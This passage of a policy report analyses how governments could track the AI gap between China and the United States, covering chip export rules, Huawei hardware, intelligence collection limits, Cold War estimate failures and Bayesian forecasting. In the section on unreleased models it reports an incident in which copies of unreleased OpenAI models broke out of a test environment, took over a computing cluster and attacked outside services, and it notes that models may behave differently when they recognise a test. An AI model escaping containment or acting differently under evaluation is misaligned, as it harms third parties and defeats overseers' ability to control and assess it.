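But a country focused on adopting AI also needs huge numbers of chips, so strong demand for them does not prove that it wants to race. Fortune also reported that Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited subscriptions to manage demand, so they would have used many of the chips they lacked to serve customers.

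The best evidence would be what a company does with its next chips. If it trains larger models while limiting customers' access, it is probably racing to build more capable AI. If it cuts prices and serves more people, it is probably putting adoption first. A large sale of American chips to China would provide a natural test. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. If Chinese frontier training stayed small after such a sale, a chip shortage could no longer explain it.

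For the companies, constraint currently seems the better explanation. Several have paid for scarce foreign computing power or taken legal risks to get it, and Brookings itself lists industry constraints as a cause. Beijing's aims are much less clear, and the companies' behaviour is only indirect evidence of them.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American law did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an opinion that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries.

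The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

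"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for 15,800 units:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Horinger has over 100 times that much. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The rule counts sites together only if they are networked to work as one, so it may restrict training more than serving customers, which a company can more easily spread across many small sites.

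The market had begun to react before the rule appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described companies hurrying to rent chips abroad because they feared new restrictions. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Afterwards, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Nvidia had temporarily suspended shipments to partners in Southeast Asia. B300 rental prices fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Lost Chinese demand may explain the fall, but a few weeks of prices are not enough to establish this.

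#### A year between models

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is accurate, the company depends heavily on rented chips. Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate the damage if it is fighting the rule, but to play it down if it is courting investors.

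A longer interval between releases raises the average lag, even if each new model arrives no further behind the leader than before. Suppose every model arrives 4 months behind. With 6 months between releases, the lag grows to 10 months before the next model appears and averages 7. With 12 months, it grows to 16 and averages 10. Other Chinese developers could release models in the meantime, unless they lost their rented chips too. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to 9 months, only a little longer than the strict estimates for early 2026.

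The rule's known starting date should make its effect easier to measure, but American companies were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. The Business Times' sources say Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of those defences, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, an analyst will struggle to say how much of the delay was due to chips.

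Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes it perform like models three or four times as large. If outside tests confirm this, the more efficient design may offset some of the lost computing power.

### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

DeepSeek is the best test of whether a Chinese developer can manage without Nvidia chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial customer traffic for V4.1 Flash. In a two-hour sample that DeepSeek published, the model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user. These speeds are practical, but DeepSeek chose the sample, and caching helped with most of the input.

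Running a finished model is much easier than training one. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance* describes how a team including Huawei used 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro, refining the model after its main training. Huawei acknowledged that its chips were used for some of V4's original training, but Quartz (2026) reported that the share was unknown. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

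Serving customers on Huawei chips could still help with training by freeing Nvidia chips for it. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. Supply is a bigger problem, because Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. One developer might therefore switch successfully while China as a whole remained short of computing power.

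### What each view predicts for 2027

| View | What an observer should see in 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China is racing | DeepSeek's gigawatt cluster under construction; new chips going into larger training runs; some developers keeping their best models private | Huawei's extra output goes mostly into cheaper services while training runs stay the same size |
| China prefers efficiency and adoption | Falling prices; continued release of weights; capacity spread over many regional sites; little effort to replace rented training clusters | Developers pay heavy premiums for scarce chips and use them for training |
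| Developers want to race but lack chips | Major releases slip; developers ration services to protect training; any loosening of controls brings larger training runs within about a year | Chips become easier to get and training runs do not grow |

These predictions are mostly inferences from the arguments, and the first and third could both be true if Beijing wants to race but its companies cannot yet compete. Analysts can use satellite images to test the first row early. A gigawatt site that will matter in 2027 should already be visible, and one that breaks ground next summer probably won't matter until 2029.

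Moonshot offers the earliest test of the third. It announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would arrive around January 2027 on its usual schedule, or July 2027 with a twelve-month interval. A January release would be weak evidence about the rule, since Moonshot would have done most of the training before the rule took effect. The model after that will provide better evidence.

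## What agencies can and cannot see

Anyone can study published scores, downloadable models, satellite images and company statements, so an intelligence agency needs a reason to collect more. It can probably add the most information about what China steals and what its government intends. It can add much less about the pace of frontier AI, because the leading laboratories are American and the law restricts what US intelligence agencies may collect about them.

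### The case for open sources

Almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American and British testers can run them on their own computers for as long as they like. Companies also need customers and investors, and a developer that hides a strong model gives up revenue.

DeepSeek's rise supports this argument. Senator Jim Banks wrote in a letter to the Pentagon that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise in 2025 (reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). But DeepSeek had hidden little. It published the training method behind R1 eleven months before releasing the model, offered the public a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and released V3, the model R1 was built on, that December. Officials had access to all of this but paid too little attention,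 and a few analysts who read technical papers would have helped them more than additional spying.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. ErnestScribbler could rework METR's time horizons because the underlying timings were available. If an agency bases an estimate on an intercepted message, only people with the right clearance can check the estimate, and few of them will have trained a large model. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, advised intelligence agencies to hire private AI specialists to help them understand what they collect.

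### What stays secret

Some of the most important facts never appear in public. Developers rarely describe their unreleased models in detail, and the training budgets they publish can mislead. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A thief who copies a rival's weights has strong reasons to hide the theft, and the victim may not notice it. Chinese leaders do not publish their private discussions of whether to race.

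| What an agency wants to know | What public sources offer | What secret collection could add |
|---|---|---|
| How good a rival's released model is | Nearly everything, if the weights are public | Little |
| How good its unreleased models are | Hints from papers, staff and release dates | Internal test results |
| What its training really cost | Company figures and estimates from chips | Purchase and rental records |
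| Whether it stole weights | Only what the victim notices and admits | Signs of the stolen files on the rival's computers |
| What Beijing intends | Speeches, plans and spending | Private deliberations |
| How good unreleased American models are | What the companies choose to publish | Very little without a company's consent |

The September advisory on distillation is a small example of what agencies can add. It alleges that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which benchmarks could not have shown. The public cannot see the evidence for this allegation, so the advisory is useful mainly to readers who trust the agencies or have clearance.

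### Release dates and laboratory dates

Public measurements of the capability lag nearly always compare release dates. A government that fears a rival's private models needs to know the lag between laboratories, which may be very different. If a developer's "wait" is the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then:

release lag = laboratory lag + follower's wait − leader's wait

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The release lag is one month, but the laboratory lag is seven. Now suppose the American company releases its model in February instead, and the Chinese company finishes in May but waits until October to release. The release lag is then eight months, and the laboratory lag is four.

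If the leader never releases its model, the follower can appear to be ahead. The public could not use Claude Mythos 5, for example, and outsiders know how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with it only because UK AISI tested both.

Unreleased models can also act in ways that affect security. IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody could have inferred the incident from the scores of OpenAI's public models.

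China may have strong private models too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that this was "quite possible" and that Americans were arrogant to assume they had the best. Axios quotes no evidence for this. The chip shortage makes a large hidden lead unlikely, since a Chinese developer would have to train the hidden model as well as the ones it sells. A private model a few months ahead of the public ones is much more plausible, because every developer has one shortly before a release.

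Rivals can also mislead on purpose. A government that wants Washington to think US chip controls have failed may exaggerate its companies' progress. A company that fears tighter controls may try to look weak by releasing a smaller model or renting chips through a foreign subsidiary. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest developer's results can be misleading.

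Banks asked the Pentagon how well it could detect China training or running advanced AI in secret data centres. He also asked which signs it would need to track, such as power, cooling and chip deliveries, and how China might hide them. Analysts can find a large campus in satellite images, but they would struggle to find the same chips spread across ordinary commercial buildings.

### What the law allows at home

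Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008, sets the main rules for US intelligence agencies. Under the order, a company incorporated in the United States counts as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have protections similar to an American citizen's.

Agencies may collect only certain categories of information about US persons, and only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The categories include public information, information the person agrees to provide, and foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. Information about the speed of Anthropic's research does not meet that definition,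 even if it matters to national security.

The order also limits who may collect foreign intelligence inside the country. The FBI takes the lead when the information is not otherwise obtainable. Other agencies may collect such information if it is significant, but not to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police, subpoena or internal security powers.

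These rules still let agencies learn some things. If Chinese spies break into an American laboratory, the FBI can investigate. If a Chinese developer's employees discuss stolen American weights, the NSA can try to intercept the conversation abroad. An American company can also volunteer information, but if it refuses, an agency that follows the law could know more about DeepSeek's next model than about OpenAI's.

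Loosening the rules to solve this would be a mistake. Presidents and Congress tightened them after investigations in the 1970s found that the agencies had spied on American citizens. A law requiring companies to report to a civilian department could produce much of the same information.

### The official record

The latest annual threat assessment contains little that would help an analyst tell Sullivan and Feldman's worlds apart. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and states that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. Its AI section does not estimate how fast the frontier is moving, how many months behind China is or how likely superintelligence is. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top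 global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the assessment than in 2024 or 2025, but the 2025 edition had already described China's ambition for 2030.

An annual assessment can also easily miss an unreleased model. The analysts used information available up to 14 March. By then Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not announce until April. The analysts may have known about the model and left it out, since the National Intelligence Council keeps further details for classified briefings.

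#### Months, not years

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Most of the statement advises business leaders on measures such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems.

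The agencies gave no evidence for "months" and did not specify what would happen by then. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the agencies cited no secret sources and that their reasoning matched what public experts had been saying. It took the warning to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year.

If that is what the agencies meant, they did well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after the statement, and the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. But CyberScoop also reported that open models were usually six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that lag to the April announcement of Mythos Preview gives an expected match between October and December. The warning was useful to businesses, but its success is not evidence that the agencies knew more than the public.

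Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, responded with the bolder claim that China was months, "if not now weeks", from matching American frontier capabilities. A month later, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 of its attempts to take over a browser, which suggests that "weeks" was wrong, at least for that skill.

Axios reported in the same week that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. The article draws on unnamed officials, but the wording of that claim is Axios's own, and no official admits it on the record. The claim is plausible, because DeepSeek had surprised many officials. But the agencies have published no earlier forecast of the lag, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were wrong by one month or by twelve.

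#### Who has the job

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The work ranges from chips and models to applications and government policy, and the State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. This scope covers replication and Chinese investment fairly well. The public text does not require an estimate of how fast the American frontier is moving, though a classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more.

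Congress gave the Pentagon a broader task in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires a committee of senior defence officials. The committee must analyse where advanced AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and assess how far adversaries are pursuing it. Its members include the under secretary for intelligence and security, but the CIA and the director of national intelligence have no reserved seats.

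The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence by 30 June that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so this is only weak evidence that neither happened. Basumallik and colleagues worry more about resources. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, it only has to meet once every three months, and its busy members may delegate the work to junior officials. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

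Banks has suggested three questions for the committee: what the Pentagon's current estimate is of the gap between Chinese and American models, how accurately the Pentagon could predict a Chinese model's abilities before release, and what it would need in order to do better. If the committee published dated answers, outsiders could later check them.

Other mandates are narrower. According to Lawfare, the same defence act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. A June amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed that the Pentagon's chief AI officer also prepare the department for artificial general intelligence. None of these public mandates puts one organisation in charge of tracking both how fast frontier AI advances and how fast it is copied.

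### Two estimates of Soviet weapons

The agencies' Cold War estimates are easier to judge, because they contained dates and numbers and the government has since declassified them.

In October 1946, American intelligence expected that the Soviet Union would be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and that mid-1953 was the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

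On 3 September, an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive debris from the test. Some analysts evidently did not hear of it in time, because a CIA memorandum of 20 September repeated the forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

The estimators did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed on detailed information about its design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium and build the device. But an agency that predicted a rival's progress only from the rival's own research would have made the same error, and agencies could make it again if a rival steals model weights.

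The missile gap was an error in the other direction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger this seemed to pose.

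A June 1961 estimate put the number of working Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September, after better satellite photography, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25. The true number was probably about four.

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but many readers took it as a forecast of what Soviet industry would build. The Soviet Union deployed only a few of its first, unwieldy missiles and waited for a better design. An analyst would make the same mistake by counting Chinese chips and assuming that all of them would train frontier models.

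In both cases, secret collection corrected the error. Moscow had not announced its test, so Washington might not have known about it for some time without the aircraft. Belief in a missile gap could have lasted for years without the satellites. These cases are good evidence that agencies can discover what a secretive rival has already built, but they give less reason to trust agencies' forecasts.

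Tracking AI is harder than tracking nuclear weapons in some ways and easier in others. A nuclear test scatters radioactive debris and a missile needs a launcher, but a training run leaves nothing comparable, and a thief can copy a finished model without moving any hardware. Comparing models is also harder than establishing whether a bomb works, because a model can match its rival at coding and trail it badly at hacking. But agencies can download some rival models and test them, which the United States could never do with Soviet bombs.

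The largest difference is that Washington in 1949 knew what its own bombs could do, so officials had to estimate only the follower's position. Officials today also have to estimate the position of the leader, a private company based near its American competitors.

### How governments could learn more from companies

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the US government about the training, security and test results of their most powerful models. The present administration revoked the order on its first day in office, as Mondaq notes.

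State laws fill only part of the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks, including risks from models they use only internally. But IFP points out that neither law calls for disclosures specific to automated AI research or would have required OpenAI to report the July break-out.

IFP supports federal bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, unprompted, shows that it can materially speed up AI research. An agency watching for self-improvement would find that report more useful than most benchmark scores.

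IFP also wants companies to publish how much better their internal models are than their public ones, along with measures of automation similar to those Chan and colleagues proposed. It would leave these disclosures voluntary. It argues that the leading companies in both countries already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would reveal little.

Agencies can't rely on voluntary disclosure for the most important advances. A company that has just found a way to double its research speed has strong commercial reasons to keep that secret, and publishing it would also alert Beijing. A short confidential report to the government seems better. If each company reported when its staff began to use a new model and how the model scored on a fixed set of tests, officials could calculate how long the leader waits before releasing a model, rather than guess.

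#### Letting staff speak

Employees may notice an acceleration before their company reports it. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), describes a hypothetical company where early estimates suggest that a new system is making research ten times as fast. Some employees worry about national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear safety.

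SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen such protections. But doubling the speed of research is legal and may not be obviously dangerous, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. Interviews would avoid this problem, since an employee could answer questions without accusing anyone. As with staff surveys, officials would still need to check the answers.

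#### Testing before release

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gives the government a way to see some models early. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Officials will use classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber skills to qualify, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners.

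The NSA runs the tests, so an intelligence agency can examine an unreleased American model with the company's consent. Developers should also find it hard to train on the test questions, which are classified. But the tests measure only cyber skills, and the order rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

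Thirty days may also be too short. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so testers with a 30-day window would have missed the first 12. A model that a company keeps for its own research has no release date to count back from, and the government might never see it.

The administration still prefers to cooperate with AI companies. In September it announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

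IFP's proposal for CAISI would fit that approach and cover models that are still far from release. IFP wants Congress to give the agency at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects and the internal use of new models. Because CAISI is a civilian body, companies might be more willing to admit its staff than the NSA's. They could still refuse, and would have more reason to if they had more to hide.

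## Turning readings into probabilities

An agency that had all the measurements it wanted would still need a rule for combining them. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, provides one:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which is why Heuer told analysts to remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well.

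The CIA tried the rule on warning problems decades ago. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks this movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. In the CIA's tests, analysts supplied only these ratios, and a computer used them to update the odds after each item of evidence. Zlotnick cites research suggesting that people judge single items of evidence better than they sum up a whole body of it.

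### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency wants to know whether Chinese developers will usually need more than nine months to match a new American capability on held-out tests (slow copying) or less (quick copying). It starts at even odds and then receives two pieces of evidence. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Evidence | Probability if copying is slow | Probability if copying is quick | Ratio | Slow copying is now |
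|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| A restricted American model is unmatched after seven months | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| Open models are four months behind on public tests | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The first item doubles the odds from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. The second halves them, which returns the probability to 50 per cent. Its ratio is no further from 1 because followers can practise on public tests, so a four-month lag could easily appear even if copying were slow.

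Officials who saw only the final 50 per cent could not tell that the evidence conflicted, and might think there was none. Nicholas Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes CIA reports from the 1970s that avoided this problem by listing the evidence alongside the probability charts.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. A Chinese model had probably matched Claude Mythos Preview in simulated network attacks after about six months, but nobody has shown a match on its other abilities. If the agency counted success in network attacks as a match, it would have to replace the first row with the opposite event, which has a probability of 0.4 under slow copying and 0.7 under quick copying. The final probability of slow copying would then be 22 per cent instead of 50.

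The same method works for Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. The analyst multiplies each world's probability by the probability of the evidence in that world, then divides each product by the sum of all eight so that the results add up to 100 per cent.

### Where the probabilities come from

The arithmetic is exact but the inputs are judgements, so the next table shows how likely slow copying would be, given both pieces of evidence, if the agency had made different assumptions. In each pair, the first number is the probability of the evidence if copying is slow, and the second is its probability if copying is quick.

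| | Open-model lag: 0.2 and 0.8 | Open-model lag: 0.4 and 0.8 | Open-model lag: 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched model: 0.8 and 0.2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Unmatched model: 0.6 and 0.3 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Unmatched model: 0.5 and 0.4 | 24% | 38% | 48% |

Sensible analysts could defend any of these assumptions, yet the resulting probabilities range from 24 to 75 per cent. The result also depends on the starting probability. An analyst who began at 20 per cent and used the original inputs would still be at 20 per cent after both pieces of evidence.

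Analysts have firmer inputs for some intelligence problems, such as identifying military units in photographs, where Schweitzer says they could check their estimates against known units. A group of ten tanks might have a 90 per cent chance of appearing in a motorised rifle battalion and a 10 per cent chance of appearing in an infantry unit, a ratio of 9. But estimating how fast AI is copied is more like the political questions Schweitzer worked on, for which he called the inputs "educated guesses". If copying has been quick since 2023, as Epoch AI's seven-month average suggests, analysts can use that record to help fill in the quick-copying column. They have no comparable period of slow copying to use for the slow-copying column.

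Most items of evidence should therefore move the odds only a little. In one of Schweitzer's examples, an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning a major attack on Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this is 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, so the chance of an attack rises only to 12 per cent. Schweitzer also warns against entering a probability of zero, because no later evidence could raise it.

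In Schweitzer's project, several analysts rated each item separately, and the reports showed the range of their answers, so readers could trace a disagreement to particular items. When the charts named the analysts, a few chose their numbers to get the result they wanted, so the project removed the names. The project correctly indicated that no major hostilities were coming, but because none came, it never showed whether the method could warn of a war.

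### Counting the same evidence twice

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting systems, derives the odds form of the rule and the condition for multiplying ratios. The pieces of evidence must be independent once the analyst assumes that either hypothesis is true. When they aren't, the second ratio has to take account of the first reading:

combined ratio = ratio of first reading × ratio of second reading given the first

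Suppose two organisations each publish a reading that favours slow copying by a ratio of 3. If the readings are independent, the combined ratio is 9, and even odds of slow copying become a probability of 90 per cent. If both organisations used the same benchmarks and the same scores, the second reading adds no information, so its ratio given the first is 1 and the probability is 75 per cent. An agency that counted both readings in full and concluded that copying was slow would put its chance of being wrong at 10 per cent, when it should be 25 per cent.

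Most overlaps are partial. If the second organisation added a few private tests, its reading might have a ratio of 1.5 given the first, which would make the probability 82 per cent. Schweitzer used a simpler rule: analysts who thought two items overlapped were asked to rate only one. This loses some information but prevents the worst mistakes. The rule would be useful for tracking AI because public indexes share many benchmarks, and a government advisory may draw on the same company logs as a blog post.

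Zlotnick noticed a less obvious kind of dependence. Suppose a large country has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks. By then, analysts who doubt that it will invade expect it to apply severe pressure instead, and moving troops to the border is a natural way to do that. Troop movements are therefore almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so they hardly change the odds, even though they look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

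The copying example has the same problem. Slow copying could mean that followers are slow at everything, or only at capabilities the leader withholds. Suppose the four-month lag on public tests has a probability of 0.1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 0.4, as in the original table. But if earlier evidence has already ruled out the first case, the right figure is 0.7, and the ratio is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.9. The probability of slow copying then falls from 67 to 64 per cent, rather than to 50.

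### Triggers and scenarios

In RAND's 2026 study, Sarma and colleagues avoid explicit odds. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities, and they tie each indicator to a question on which experts disagree. For example, scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems help show whether current methods can produce general intelligence, and the share of AI research done by AI helps show whether progress could accelerate itself.

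They also want planners who assume that very advanced AI is far off to revise that assumption if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Officials may find it easier to agree on a trigger than on a likelihood ratio, since nobody has to guess a probability. But a trigger doesn't show how far to revise an estimate. Suppose AI is 90 per cent likely to end up doing more than half of research if progress is about to accelerate, and 60 per cent likely to do so if progress stays bounded. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so passing the halfway mark would raise a 50 per cent estimate of acceleration only to 60 per cent. The trigger also needs to specify whether "half" refers to tasks or time, because half of all research tasks may take far less than half of researchers' time.

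Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. The right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee, which is a good reason not to commit to a policy in advance. An agency could still commit to publishing a new estimate within, say, 30 days of a trigger.

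The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assigns no likelihoods to its five scenarios. It argues that more data and calculated probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones in Open Frontier, while in Take-Off the United States controls access to the best systems and China is close behind.

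Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that exclude one another, as Schweitzer stressed, so the five scenarios would not suit it in any case. According to the British report, the real future is likely to contain elements of every scenario and may move from one to another. The eight worlds fit the rule better, although their three axes are really ranges.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a similar Canadian exercise, a 2025 workshop with about 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials. Participants considered what would happen if each scenario came true, rather than which was most likely. One of the main variables was the number of leading developers and the gap between them.

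Scenarios like these are good for finding weaknesses in a plan, but a minister cannot use them to decide which danger to spend money on first. Scenario writers also find it hard to avoid judging likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a complete stall in AI progress unlikely, and the British report predicts that a few companies will continue to dominate the frontier. Both are probability judgements, but they are too vague to score for accuracy.

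### Numbers or words

Many intelligence professionals distrust numerical odds. In his textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for the US agencies, said in 2007 that precise numbers would imply more rigour than it intended. In the copying example, reporting 67 per cent would overstate what the agency knew.

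But words can mislead more than numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Experimental evidence also supports using numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about international events between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the broad categories that intelligence agencies express in words. The loss was not confined to extreme probabilities or short-range questions. However, every question had to be precise enough for judges to settle, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. "Copying is slow" is much vaguer,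 so the result supports numbers for precise questions about AI more strongly than for the eight worlds.

People also tend to choose numbers that are too extreme. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials, most of them military officers or civilians on advanced courses. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. They were in effect giving odds of 9 to 1 when about 1.4 to 1 would have been accurate.

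Friedman found similar biases whether officials used words or numbers, so switching to words would not remove them. Two minutes of training helped significantly. Friedman's data came from surveys, and finished intelligence reports may be less biased. An earlier study that Friedman cites found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were, overall, underconfident.

The best compromise is probably to give a range and show the inputs. An agency could report a 35 to 65 per cent probability of slow copying and name the assumption that affects the estimate most. As Zlotnick pointed out, analysts who use words instead of numbers disagree just as much, but their disagreements are harder to see.

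### When policy changes the reading

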